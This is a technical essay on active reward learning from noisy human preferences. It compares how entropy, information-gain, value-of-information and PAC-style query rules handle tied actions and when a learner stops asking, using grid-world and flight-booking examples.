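A person choosing between two tied options is in effect answering with an error rate of one half. In the Boltzmann model, the error rate depends on the gap in value. With β = 2, it is 50% for a tie, 12% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 2. Because the error rate varies between questions, reward learning breaks the condition under which answer entropy is safe. Tied options also get even odds in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, where Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020)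 instead assume that the person's error in judging the difference between two options follows a bell curve.

The same problem occurs outside reward learning. *Beyond Labels* (2026), on choosing questions for human labellers, subtracts the expected noise in the answers so that the learner avoids asking about neutral words such as "table", where most of the uncertainty comes from the labellers. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured the effect of leaving the noise in, using images for which the exact uncertainty was available. For the same number of labels, choosing images by the learner's own uncertainty, excluding the noise, improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by the entropy of the prediction, which includes it.

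### The jail

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed an entropy rule for choosing where a demonstration should start. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the only earlier method designed to request whole trajectories, and call it action entropy. For each possible starting state s₀, the learner imagines the demonstrations τ that the person might give and adds up the entropy of its own forecast at every step:

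$$\text{score}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H(a \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The forecast for each state averages the person's choice probabilities over all the reward hypotheses. Its uncertainty therefore combines ignorance about the reward with the person's indifference between tied actions, and summing that uncertainty over the whole trajectory does not separate the two.

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rule on the grid with the jail cell, which the agent can never leave and where all actions have the same effect. The grid had 36 squares, and the agent could stay put or move in any of four directions. The learner was given the rewards for the goal (100) and an ordinary square (−1), but not the penalties for mud, water and lava, each of which could be anything from 0 to 100. The simulated demonstrator followed the Boltzmann model with β = 4.

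The action-entropy rule selected the jail for every demonstration, and the learner learned nothing useful. Two rules based on expected information gain, one about the reward and the other about the regret of the learner's policy, found an optimal policy within ten steps in all 16 runs.

The jail scores higher than every other starting square for two reasons. All five actions are equally likely there, so each step adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the most that five actions allow. The demonstration also never ends, because the agent cannot reach the goal. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) used a similar grid in an earlier workshop paper, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and had to cut these demonstrations off after 15 steps. A start in the jail then scores about 24 nats, the most any start can score.

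If the learner asks for single actions instead of trajectories, the same problem can arise in any task with a terminal state. Nothing the agent does in that state matters, so a Boltzmann demonstrator chooses uniformly among the actions there. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the action-entropy rule will therefore always ask about terminal states if allowed to.

A designer could fix both cases by removing these known ties from the list of possible questions. Bajgar and colleagues also built the jail grid as a counterexample. Their results on random grids are harder to dismiss.

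### Random grids

On the eight-by-eight grids with a random reward for each square, the action-entropy rule learned at first but made little progress after about the fiftieth question. Bajgar and colleagues report that it got stuck on states where several actions were similarly good. The two information-gain rules ended with less uncertainty about the reward and lower regret.

These grids have no jail, but they contain some exact ties. An agent that walks into the edge stays where it is. In a corner, two of the moves do the same as staying put, so three of the five actions are identical. If staying in the corner is best, the entropy of the person's choice there cannot fall below ln 3, even when the learner knows the reward perfectly.

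Near-ties add to the problem. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.1 and the learner does not know which is better. With β at 2, the person picks the better one only 55% of the time. The answer entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as for a pair with a large difference in value, but the information gain is just 0.005 nats. A designer cannot exclude near-ties in advance, because which actions are nearly tied depends on the unknown reward.

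The workshop paper found the same pattern on seven-by-seven random grids with a noisier demonstrator. The action-entropy rule beat random questions early on and then levelled off. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that action entropy may track expected information closely at the start, when the learner knows almost nothing. Later, much of the remaining entropy may come from the demonstrator's own randomness. A short test could therefore overstate how well the rule works.

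That paper also tried a rule that ignores the person's noise and asks about the state where the learner is most uncertain about the actions' values, Q*. On the jail grid, this rule did better than random questions at first and then worse, because it kept choosing states whose uncertainty no demonstration could remove. This can happen, for example, because demonstrations reveal only differences in value between the actions in a state. If the learner is unsure whether all the actions in a state are worth 10 or all are worth 50, a demonstration won't help, because the person behaves the same way in both cases.

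A rule can avoid this problem without measuring information. Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed in 2018 that the learner should query the state where its current policy might lose the most value, judged by a pessimistic estimate of its regret. In the jail, the learner loses no value whichever action it takes, so the jail scores zero. On the eight-by-eight grids, this rule did about as well as the two rules based on information gain.

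Action entropy also doesn't save much computing time. In these experiments, drawing samples from the posterior took between five seconds and five minutes per question, and Bajgar and colleagues found that every rule they tested added negligible time by comparison.

### Uncertainty about the choice probabilities

An older rule, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced in 2009, handles known ties correctly but has a different fault. Each reward hypothesis implies a set of probabilities for the person's choice in a state. The rule picks the state where the learner is most uncertain about those probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues call it policy entropy.

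Policy entropy is easy to confuse with action entropy. In the jail, every hypothesis predicts that the person will choose each action one fifth of the time. Action entropy is at its maximum because the learner cannot predict the next action, while policy entropy is zero because the learner is certain of the probabilities. The workshop paper also attributes the failures of the policy-entropy rule to ties such as the jail, which does not fit this definition of policy entropy.

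The rule fails because it gives full weight to differences that a person's answers would rarely reveal. In one of Bajgar and colleagues' examples, the learner chooses which of two states to ask about. Each state has two actions, and β is 2.

In the first state, the second action is worth 1 and the first is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability. The first action is certainly best. Still, the two possible rewards imply slightly different choice probabilities, and since they are equally likely the policy entropy is 1 bit. In the second state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. This gives three possible sets of choice probabilities:

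- The actions are tied, with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the person chooses each half the time.
- The first action is better, with probability 0.09, and the person chooses it 88% of the time.
- The second action is better, also with probability 0.09, and the person chooses it 88% of the time.

The policy entropy is

$$-0.82 \log_2 0.82 - 2 \times 0.09 \log_2 0.09 = 0.860 \text{ bits}$$

The rule therefore selects the first state, where it is already clear what to do. The learner should instead ask about the second state, where the two actions are probably tied but there is a 9% chance that the one it would choose is worse. A learner meant to find every optimal action has even more reason to ask about the second state, because it has not yet determined whether both actions there are optimal.

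Policy entropy measures how much the learner would learn about the choice probabilities from unlimited answers. In the first state, learning this would take a very long time because the person picks the inferior action only about once in 3,000 choices if the better one is worth 5, and about once in 163,000 if it is worth 7. A single answer therefore provides only about 0.0001 nats of information, compared with 0.059 nats in the second state. The table compares the three measures in nats, with β = 2.

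| Situation | Action entropy | Policy entropy | Information gain about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three flights, known to be tied | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two flights, one worth 1 and the other 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| First state: best action known, its exact value unknown | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.0001 |
| Second state: two actions, probably tied | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

Action entropy ranks the state with a known tie highest, and policy entropy cannot distinguish the undecided return trip from a state where the best action is already clear. Only information gain ranks the return trip alone in first place.

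In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues sorted the probabilities into ten buckets before computing the entropy, as the original rule does. If the buckets are equally wide, the rule no longer fails in their own example, because both probabilities for the first state are above 0.999 and fall into the same bucket. But it can still fail when the probabilities are further apart. If the first action were worth either 1 or 2 more than the second, the person would choose it 88% or 98% of the time. Those probabilities fall into different buckets, so the state would again score 1 bit, although the best action is known and one answer would provide only 0.022 nats. On the eight-by-eight grids, policy entropy did worse than the information-gain rules on both regret and uncertainty about the reward.

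### Comparing a trajectory with itself

Learners that ask for comparisons can fail in the same way. For several years, a popular way to choose comparisons was volume removal, which aims to eliminate as much as possible of the range of reward hypotheses with each answer. When an answer q arrives, the products in Bayes' rule add up, before rescaling, to P(q), the probability that the learner gave to that answer in advance. The answer has therefore "removed" a volume of 1 − P(q). Averaging over the possible answers gives the score of a question:

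$$V = \sum_q P(q)\,\big(1 - P(q)\big) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

This score depends only on how evenly the learner spreads its predicted probability over the answers. With two options it is 2P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the first. It is highest at P = 1/2 and falls symmetrically on either side, as answer entropy does, so the two measures rank two-way comparisons in the same order.

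Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the rule absurdly gives the highest possible score to a question whose options are all identical. With K options, the predicted probabilities add up to one, so their squares add up to at least 1/K, and the score, which is one minus this sum, is at most 1 − 1/K. If all K options are identical, each has a probability of 1/K and the question reaches this limit.

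For the travel assistant, "A or A?" scores 0.5, "A or B?" and "B or C?" score 0.43, and "A or C?" scores 0.21. R1 and R2 each start with a probability of one half. Whichever "A" the traveller picks, both probabilities are halved to a quarter, which removes half of the total volume. Rescaling then restores both to one half, so the answer hasn't changed the assistant's beliefs.

Expected information gain ranks the same question last. The answer has the same probabilities under every hypothesis, so the gain is zero, the lowest possible value. Volume removal gives this useless question the same maximum score as an ideal one, which provides about one bit of information. For the ideal question, half of the hypotheses predict one answer with near certainty and the other half predict the other.

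Volume removal is mathematically guaranteed to remove nearly as much volume by choosing questions one at a time as the best possible plan would. In their later journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues remark that this guarantee has little bearing on learning, because it concerns the volume before rescaling. Asking "A or A?" repeatedly scores very well by that measure, even though the answers give no information about the reward.

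Researchers had nevertheless found that volume removal worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the score being hard to maximise. It has many local peaks, and a search usually stops at one of them rather than the true maximum. The question it finds may be more informative than the highest-scoring one, so a better search algorithm could make the learner worse.

Even when the options differ, volume removal tends to pick pairs that are almost equally good. Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and throwing an object into a basket, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Both methods chose from a fixed pool of 500,000 randomly generated questions. Information gain learned the reward faster in all four tasks, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes on its questions, especially early on.

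Adding an "about equal" answer helps because it gives an indifferent person a predictable answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, people notice only differences above a certain size. With the setting they used, someone shown two identical options answers "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. Because the answers are no longer equally likely, the identical pair is no longer the best possible question for volume removal, but it still scores 0.64, close to the limit of 0.67 for three answers. The extra answer improved volume removal in the simulations, but information gain was still clearly faster with or without it.

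Similar rules are still used for language models. *CoAct* (2026), which collects human preferences to train these models, includes as one of its baselines a 2024 rule by Muldrew and colleagues that selects the pairs of responses for which the model's predicted preference is least certain. The rule can select two equally good responses however well the model has already learned what people want.

### What information gain depends on

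To subtract the part of the entropy that comes from the person, a learner needs a model of how the person chooses. If a tie holds under every hypothesis, as in the jail, errors in this model don't affect the result, because all the hypotheses predict the same answers and the gain is zero at any β. If a tie holds only under some hypotheses, the model's accuracy matters, and Bıyık and colleagues name it as the main limitation of their approach.

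Suppose R2 is true, so the traveller prefers A to B, but the traveller is careless and has a β of only 0.5. They will pick A about 62 times in 100. An assistant that assumes a β of 2 expects 88 A choices under R2 and 50 under R1. It will treat the 62 as evidence for R1 by more than 200 million to one, conclude that the flights are tied, and stop asking about them because asking about a known tie provides no information.

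The learner also needs a sound posterior, because it has to measure how far its hypotheses disagree. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested the same information-gain rule on random grids with three methods of estimating the posterior. One method, AVRIL, was badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained the true reward for only 52% of squares, and the learner stalled after ten questions. With the paper's new method, whose 90% ranges were right 90% of the time, the learner did almost as well as with a slow reference method that samples from the true posterior.

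The new method is also fast enough for larger problems. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task with continuous states, the learner started with one demonstration and chose the starting state for each further demonstration from 100 candidates. Choosing by information gain about the reward did substantially better than choosing at random, as did Brown and colleagues' regret-based rule.

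## Why may a learner stop asking before it has found every optimal action?

A learner can avoid wasting questions on tied actions by asking only when the answer could improve its decision. It stops once no answer would change what it does. By then it may have found one good action without determining whether others are just as good. In the flight example, such a learner stops without asking any questions.

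### The value of a better decision

The expected value of information of a question is how much better the learner expects its decision to be after hearing the answer. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, take the expected value of the best plan after the answer and subtract the expected value of the best plan before it. For a single decision, this is

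$$\mathrm{EVOI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

where y is the answer to question q. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, use an equivalent measure, which they call expected myopic gain. They also use a shortcut. A plan's expected value under an uncertain reward equals its value under the average reward, so the learner only has to find one best plan for each possible answer.

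The assistant starts with even odds on R1 (1, 1, 0) and R2 (1, 0, 0), so the average reward is (1, 0.5, 0) and it would book A. If it asks "A or B?" with β at 2, the average reward becomes (1, 0.81, 0) if the traveller picks B and (1, 0.36, 0) if the traveller picks A. The assistant books A in both cases, so asking doesn't improve its booking. No other question would improve it either, because A is optimal under both hypotheses. An assistant that prefers, even slightly, not to take up the traveller's time therefore books A without asking, while B still has an even chance of being optimal.

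A learner that maximises information gain about the reward would still ask "A or B?" (0.090 nats) and never "A or C?" (0 nats), so it would gradually learn whether B is optimal.

The value of information is positive when the learner does not know which flight to book. On the return trip, one flight is worth 1 and the other 0, and the learner considers each equally likely to be the better one. One answer raises the expected value of its booking from 0.5 to 0.88, so the question is worth 0.38.

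Even there, a learner that looks only one question ahead stops early, a limitation that Cohn and colleagues' measure shares. If a second answer contradicted the first, the flights would be back at even odds, and the assistant would have no reason to switch. No single answer can improve the booking, so a second question alone has a value of zero. Two more questions together would be worth 0.08, because two contrary answers would change the booking, so asking both would cut the chance of booking the wrong flight from 12% to 4%.

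Zhang and colleagues allow only one question, but it can offer several plans at once. They assume that the person always picks the best plan on offer, so the value of offering a set q is

$$\sum_R P(R)\,\max_{\pi \in q} V_R(\pi)$$

where V_R(π) is the value of plan π under reward R. Their method starts with the plan that looks best and keeps adding whichever plan raises this sum the most. For a set of two, the result is worth at least 75% of the best possible set. In the flight example, offering A alone is worth 1. Adding B or C leaves the sum at 1, so the method has no reason to prefer B to C as the second option.

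### If flight A sells out

B is a safe fallback under R1 and R2, but some other hypotheses make it risky. Let R4 have rewards (1, 0, 1), so the traveller likes A and C equally and does not want B. Suppose R1 and R4 are the only hypotheses and are equally likely.

A is optimal under both possible rewards, so every question again has a decision value of zero and the assistant books A without asking. If the airline then cancels A and the traveller is out of reach, the assistant must guess between B and C and expects to lose 0.5. If it had asked "B or C?" beforehand, it would pick the right flight 88% of the time and expect to lose 0.12. That question provides 0.33 nats of information about the reward, so a learner that maximised information gain would have asked it.

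### Comparing the best plans under different rewards

Some rules look for hypotheses that disagree about what to do. Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed one in 2020, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, call the maximum-regret rule. The learner takes two reward hypotheses, R and R′, and finds the best trajectory under each, ξ and ξ′. It scores the pair by how much value it would lose by confusing the two hypotheses:

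$$P(R)\,P(R')\,\big[\,R(\xi) - R(\xi') + R'(\xi') - R'(\xi)\,\big]$$

It then asks the person to compare ξ and ξ′ for the highest-scoring pair.

For the flights, whether the learner ever asks about B depends on how the planner breaks ties, which is arbitrary. The best flight under R2 is A, but under R1 the planner could return A or B. If it returns A, the only question is "A or A?", which has a score of zero. If it returns B, choosing the flight for the wrong hypothesis loses no reward if R1 is true and 1 if R2 is true, so the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the learner asks "A or B?".

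Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the method that Lindner and colleagues introduced, has the same weakness. It works in four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find an optimal policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in total reward is the most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that provides the most information about this difference.
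4. Update the posterior and repeat. At the end, return the best policy for the average reward.

If G(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi) - G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\ \text{answer to } q\big)$$

where I is the expected information gain. If the planner always returns A, the list of candidates contains only A and there is nothing to compare. If it sometimes returns B for R1, the list contains both. The difference between A and B is 0 under R1 and 1 under R2, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. "A or B?" and "B or C?" each provide 0.090 nats about it, so the learner asks one of them. Breaking ties at random would put B on the list sooner or later.

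Lindner and colleagues also considered maximising information about which policy is optimal. They rejected this partly because the learner would have to keep probabilities for every possible policy, and they argued that identifying the best policy matters less when the leading ones have similar returns. In their main implementation, beliefs about the reward follow a bell curve, and the learner picks the two candidate policies whose difference in return has the largest variance. It therefore tends not to pick pairs already known to be nearly tied.

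### How PAC-EIG treats equal actions

A policy is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is below a tolerance ε. Bajgar and colleagues designed a rule called PAC-EIG to reach this standard, where EIG stands for expected information gain. In each state, the learner's current choice π(s) is the action most likely to be optimal. The learner compares this choice with every alternative a:

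$$R^*(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

It then gives its choice one of three labels relative to that alternative:

- "correct" if R*(s, a) is zero
- "approximately correct" if R*(s, a) is above zero but below ε(1 − γ)
- "not correct" if R*(s, a) is ε(1 − γ) or more.

The learner does not know the true Q*, so it is uncertain about the labels. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain about all the labels together.

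The maximum in the formula turns every negative difference into zero, so an alternative exactly as good as the learner's choice gets the same label as one that is much worse. In the flight example, the learner chooses A, and the labels are as follows.

| Alternative | Difference from A under R1 | Label under R1 | Difference from A under R2 | Label under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | correct | −1 | correct |
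| C | −1 | correct | −1 | correct |

The labels are the same whether or not B is as good as A. The learner is therefore certain of the labels, so every question has zero information gain, and it stops without knowing which is the case.

Bajgar and colleagues chose these labels after considering simpler measures. In one of their examples, the learner can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two risky actions, one worth 50 and the other −100, but it does not know which is which. Each risky action has an expected value of −25, so a learner that maximises expected value plays safe. Its regret is then certain to be 50. If it asked questions only to gain information about its total regret, it would have nothing to learn and would stop, although it is definitely making a mistake. Comparing the safe action with each risky one separately solves this problem, because the learner does not know which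 risky action is better.

Measuring regret one decision at a time also shows where a question would help. Suppose a learner faces two decisions in a row. At the first, one option is worth 2 and the other −2. At the second, one is worth 10 and the other −10. At each decision, the learner considers both options equally likely to be the better one. With γ at 0.9, its expected regret is 11 from the first decision onward and 10 from the second. A learner that asks wherever the regret from there onward is largest, as under the 2018 rule by Brown, Cui and Niekum, therefore asks about the first decision. If the answers are reliable, this reduces the expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, only from 10.5 to 9.5. Asking about the second decision would have reduced it to 1.

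### What the PAC guarantee promises

PAC-EIG was the first rule of its kind with a guarantee for people who make mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the learner reaches the PAC standard after a limited number of questions on average. If no policy yet meets the standard, there must be a state where the learner's choice has at least a δ/|S| chance of being "not correct", where |S| is the number of states. The same choice has at least a 1/|A| chance of being optimal, where |A| is the number of actions. A Boltzmann demonstrator would behave differently in these two cases, so asking about that state provides at least a minimum amount of information:

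$$I_{\min} = \frac{\delta\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}{4\,|A|^2\,(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}$$

The total uncertainty about the labels, over all the choices the learner might make, is at most ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1). Dividing this bound by the minimum information gain per question gives an upper limit on the expected number of questions.

With two actions, one state, δ = 0.1 and β(1 − γ)ε = 1, the minimum is 0.0025 nats and the uncertainty is at most 2.20 nats, so the limit is about 880 questions, which is very loose. Suppose the two actions differ by exactly the tolerance, and the learner initially thinks each is equally likely to be better. The person picks the better action 73% of the time. The learner becomes more than 90% sure once the person has picked one action three more times than the other, which takes about six questions on average.

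The gap is even larger in bigger problems. For the ten-by-ten grid in Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, with five actions and their tolerance, the formula gives a limit of about nine trillion questions, but a version of PAC-EIG met the standard within 50. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the limit is tight. They see its main value as showing that the learner cannot get stuck forever on an uninformative state, as the action-entropy rule did in the jail.

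The guarantee also doesn't require the learner to find other optimal actions. In the flight example, the learner meets the PAC standard for any ε and δ before it asks anything.

### Which action is "the best"?

A learner could instead seek information about which action is best, but this is not well defined when actions can tie. If R1 and R2 are equally likely, A is optimal with probability 1, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0. These numbers sum to 1.5, so they are not a probability distribution and the entropy formula does not apply.

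Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, solve this problem with a tie-breaking rule for learners that choose each action with the probability that it is optimal. An action then counts as the best if it is optimal and the rule selects it. The rule can choose at random among the optimal actions at every step, or choose once and keep that choice for a while. They note that no rule is needed if the learner's beliefs are continuous, because exact ties then have zero probability.

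The tie-breaking rule can determine whether the learner asks about B at all. The table shows the results for the same beliefs about the reward under three rules, with β = 2.

| Rule for ties | Probability that A is "the best" | Probability that B is "the best" | Entropy (nats) | Information gain of "A or B?" about the best action (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.027 |
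| Prefer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.090 |

If the rule prefers A, the learner is certain that A is the best action, and its calculation leaves out whether B is also optimal. If the rule prefers B, the best action is B under R1 and A under R2, so finding the best action also reveals whether B is optimal. This works only because the learner already knows that A is optimal. A rule that prefers B could also hide a tie between B and some other action.

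A fixed tie-breaking rule can also hide a tie in the person's answers, just as a traveller's habits can. Zhang and colleagues assume that an indifferent person picks the option with the lowest number. If the flights are numbered in the order A, B, C, no comparison can separate R1 from R2. If B came before A, the person would answer "A or B?" with B under R1 and A under R2, so that one question would separate them.

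### Choosing which differences matter

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide when two rewards count as similar. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that is higher the more alike two rewards are in the behaviour they produce. The learner does not know the true reward, so it draws two hypotheses from its posterior and treats one as the truth and the other as what it has learned. It picks the question after which it expects two such draws to be the most alike:

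$$\text{score}(q) = \sum_y \frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\big[P(y \mid q, R)\,P(y \mid q, R')\,f(R,R')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[P(y \mid q, R)\big]}$$

This form uses only the learner's current beliefs, so the learner doesn't have to draw new samples for every possible answer. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain about the reward is a special case.

They tested three versions of f. One measures how well each reward predicts the choices a person would make under the other. Another uses EPIC, an existing measure of distance between rewards that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is optimal. The third turns each reward into a Boltzmann distribution over a set of trajectories and measures the distance between the two distributions.

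With the third version, the learner does ask about B. The Boltzmann probabilities for the flights are (0.42, 0.42, 0.16) under R1 and (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) under R2. These are 0.27 apart, and two draws from the posterior differ half the time, so the expected distance is 0.133. "A or B?" and "B or C?" both reduce it to 0.111, while "A or C?" leaves it unchanged. But this version would also ask questions to distinguish R1 from R3 (1, 1, 0.5), even though both have the same optimal flights.

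If f instead measured only the value lost by acting on the wrong hypothesis, and the learner booked A under both hypotheses, no question would improve the score. The learner would then stop immediately, as it would if it used the expected value of information. A designer who wants the learner to find every optimal action therefore needs an f that depends on the whole set of optimal actions.

Ellis and colleagues compared their rule with information gain about the reward on tasks where the learned reward had to work in a new setting. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the learned reward was then used for a different arm. In another, the learner used comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions to learn what makes writing good, and they tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. In both tests, and in a third with artificial data,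 their rule produced rewards that matched the true reward up to 85% more closely in the new setting. Simulated people gave the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

### Do decision-based rules save questions?

A learner saves the most queries on tasks where much of the reward does not affect the decision. Lindner and colleagues tested simulated robots that had to move forward along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for ratings of 20 short clips of movement. The table shows the regret after these ratings for two robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant".

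| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position, then about clips further along as the robot learned to travel further. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL did better because it knew the relevant parts of the reward better, though the reward it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall. But it took about 40 hours in the corridor, compared with two or three for the other methods.

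IDRL helped less in other experiments. In a driving task, it was only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. Lindner and colleagues also tested a version with neural networks on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 comparisons. It learned faster on average, but did worse than random questions on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, a running robot task.

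Cohn and colleagues compared value gain with policy uncertainty, the rule by Lopes, Melo and Montesano. The learner had a grid of 441 squares and 2,500 reward hypotheses, and could ask five questions about what to do in particular squares. Value gain was best for the first question at every discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.2, where only the near future counts, policy uncertainty did no better than random questions because it asked about decisions far from the start. At 0.99, policy uncertainty was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions. Choosing the best single question each time, as value gain does, doesn't always produce the best series of questions. At 0.999, value gain was ahead again because it concentrated its questions on the area around the goal, where the agent would spend most of its time.

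Limited computing time can reverse the ranking of value gain and policy uncertainty. In a driving simulator, the learner could evaluate a question about 200 times faster with policy uncertainty than with value gain, so it could search many more questions. When it had less than about three seconds to choose, it found a better question using policy uncertainty. A hybrid method used policy uncertainty to rank 16 random questions, then value gain to choose among the highest-ranked ones. It did at least as well as both other methods at every time limit.

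The two rules also treat ties differently. For policy uncertainty, Cohn and colleagues assume that an optimal policy splits its choices evenly between tied actions. In the flight example, the traveller would then book A half the time under R1 and always under R2. The learner doesn't know which of these probabilities is right, so under policy uncertainty it asks for a booking, while value gain gives the same question a value of zero.

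Focusing on decisions can make ties harder to find, as Bajgar and colleagues' ten-by-ten grid shows. The learner did best there when it gave little weight to squares that its current policy rarely visits. But if two routes to the goal are equally good, the current policy may use only one. The squares on the other route then get little weight, so the learner has little reason to find out that the route is just as good.

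All three groups measured how good the final policy was, and none counted how many of the optimal actions the learner had found. Their results therefore support decision-based rules only for learners that need one good policy.

### Is one good action enough?

Stopping early is often the right decision if the goal is to find one good policy. In the flight example, a traveller who needs one ticket loses nothing if the assistant books A and never finds out about B, and answering questions about B would take up their time. On the return trip, the learner stops only because it doesn't look far enough ahead, so stopping there is the wrong decision.

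The assistant has failed if the goal is to learn the reward, because its uncertainty is still 0.693 nats. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments. The assistant has also failed if the goal is to find every optimal action, because it has learned nothing about B.

Supporters of decision-based rules can reply that knowing about B matters only if it affects some later decision, and that the designer can include that decision in the calculation. Suppose R1 and R4 are equally likely, and there is a 10% chance that A will become unavailable when it is too late to ask. "B or C?" is then worth 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.038, and the assistant should ask it if the penalty for asking is smaller than that. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that IDRL could look for a reward that leads to good policies across a range of environments.

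Including the possibility of a cancellation does not always give the questions value. Under R1 and R2, the assistant would switch to B whatever the traveller had answered, so the questions would still be worth nothing. They gain value if the assistant can pay to protect A. Suppose A will sell out unless the assistant pays 0.4 to hold a seat. Paying leaves the traveller with 0.6, and switching to B is worth 0.5 on average, so the assistant would pay. If it first asks "A or B?" and the traveller picks B, the expected value of B rises to 0.81 and the assistant switches to B instead of paying. The traveller picks B 31% of the time, so the question is worth about 0.064. A designer who had not thought of seat holds would have given it a value of zero.

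## What does it take to find all optimal actions?

To find every optimal action, a learner has to choose questions that help identify the whole optimal set, and it has to accept a tolerance for how close in reward two actions must be to count as tied. Noisy answers can show that the gap between two actions is smaller than the tolerance, but no finite number of them can show that the gap is exactly zero. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

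### The optimal set as the unknown

A learner can compute expected information gain for any unknown quantity, including the optimal set 𝒜*. If R1 (1, 1, 0) and R2 (1, 0, 0) are equally likely, the question "A or B?" has an expected information gain of 0.090 nats about the set, so the assistant asks it at once. A learner that values a question only when the answer could improve its decision would book A without asking, since A is optimal under both rewards.

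With only R1 and R2, the set also reveals the reward, but adding R3 (1, 1, 0.5) separates the two goals. To score a question q with answer y, the assistant groups the hypotheses that share a set S, such as R1 and R3, and averages their predicted answers:

$$I(q) = H(y) - \sum_S P(\mathcal{A}^* = S)\, H(y \mid \mathcal{A}^* = S)$$

Uncertainty about which reward within a group is true now counts as noise. The table gives the scores in nats, with β = 2 and R1 and R3 equally likely.

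| Probability that B is optimal | "A or B?": gain about the reward | "A or B?": gain about the optimal set | "B or C?": gain about the reward | "B or C?": gain about the optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.053 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

At 90%, a learner designed to identify the reward switches to the query "B or C?", because the answer also helps to separate R1 from R3. A learner designed to find the optimal set continues with the query "A or B?". Once B is certain to be optimal, the second learner needs no more queries, while the first continues with queries about C.

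In practice, the learner has to stop asking questions before it is certain. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when every question scores below zero. They proved that this is the right time to stop if the goal is to learn the reward function. If the penalty is 0.01 nats per question and R1 and R2 are the only hypotheses, the assistant stops when the probability that B is optimal reaches about 97%.

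The number of possible sets of optimal actions grows quickly. A single state with ten actions has 1,023 possible sets, and a longer task has a set for every state. A learner that works with samples of the reward has to count only the sets that appear in its samples.

Continuous beliefs cause a more serious problem. If the learner's beliefs about each reward follow a bell curve, exact ties have zero probability, as Guo and colleagues noted. The optimal set then always contains a single action, so the score reduces to information about which action is best. To identify the second flight as well, the learner needs a tolerance ε and must look for every action whose value is within ε of the highest.

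### The cost of showing that two actions are equal

Suppose A and B are tied and the traveller follows the Boltzmann model, so each answer to "A or B?" is a coin toss. The assistant wants to rule out the possibility that A is better by some gap Δ. If that were true, the traveller would pick A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). Each answer provides, on average, this much evidence against the gap:

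$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1/2}{1-p} = \ln\cosh\frac{\beta\Delta}{2} \approx \frac{(\beta\Delta)^2}{8}$$

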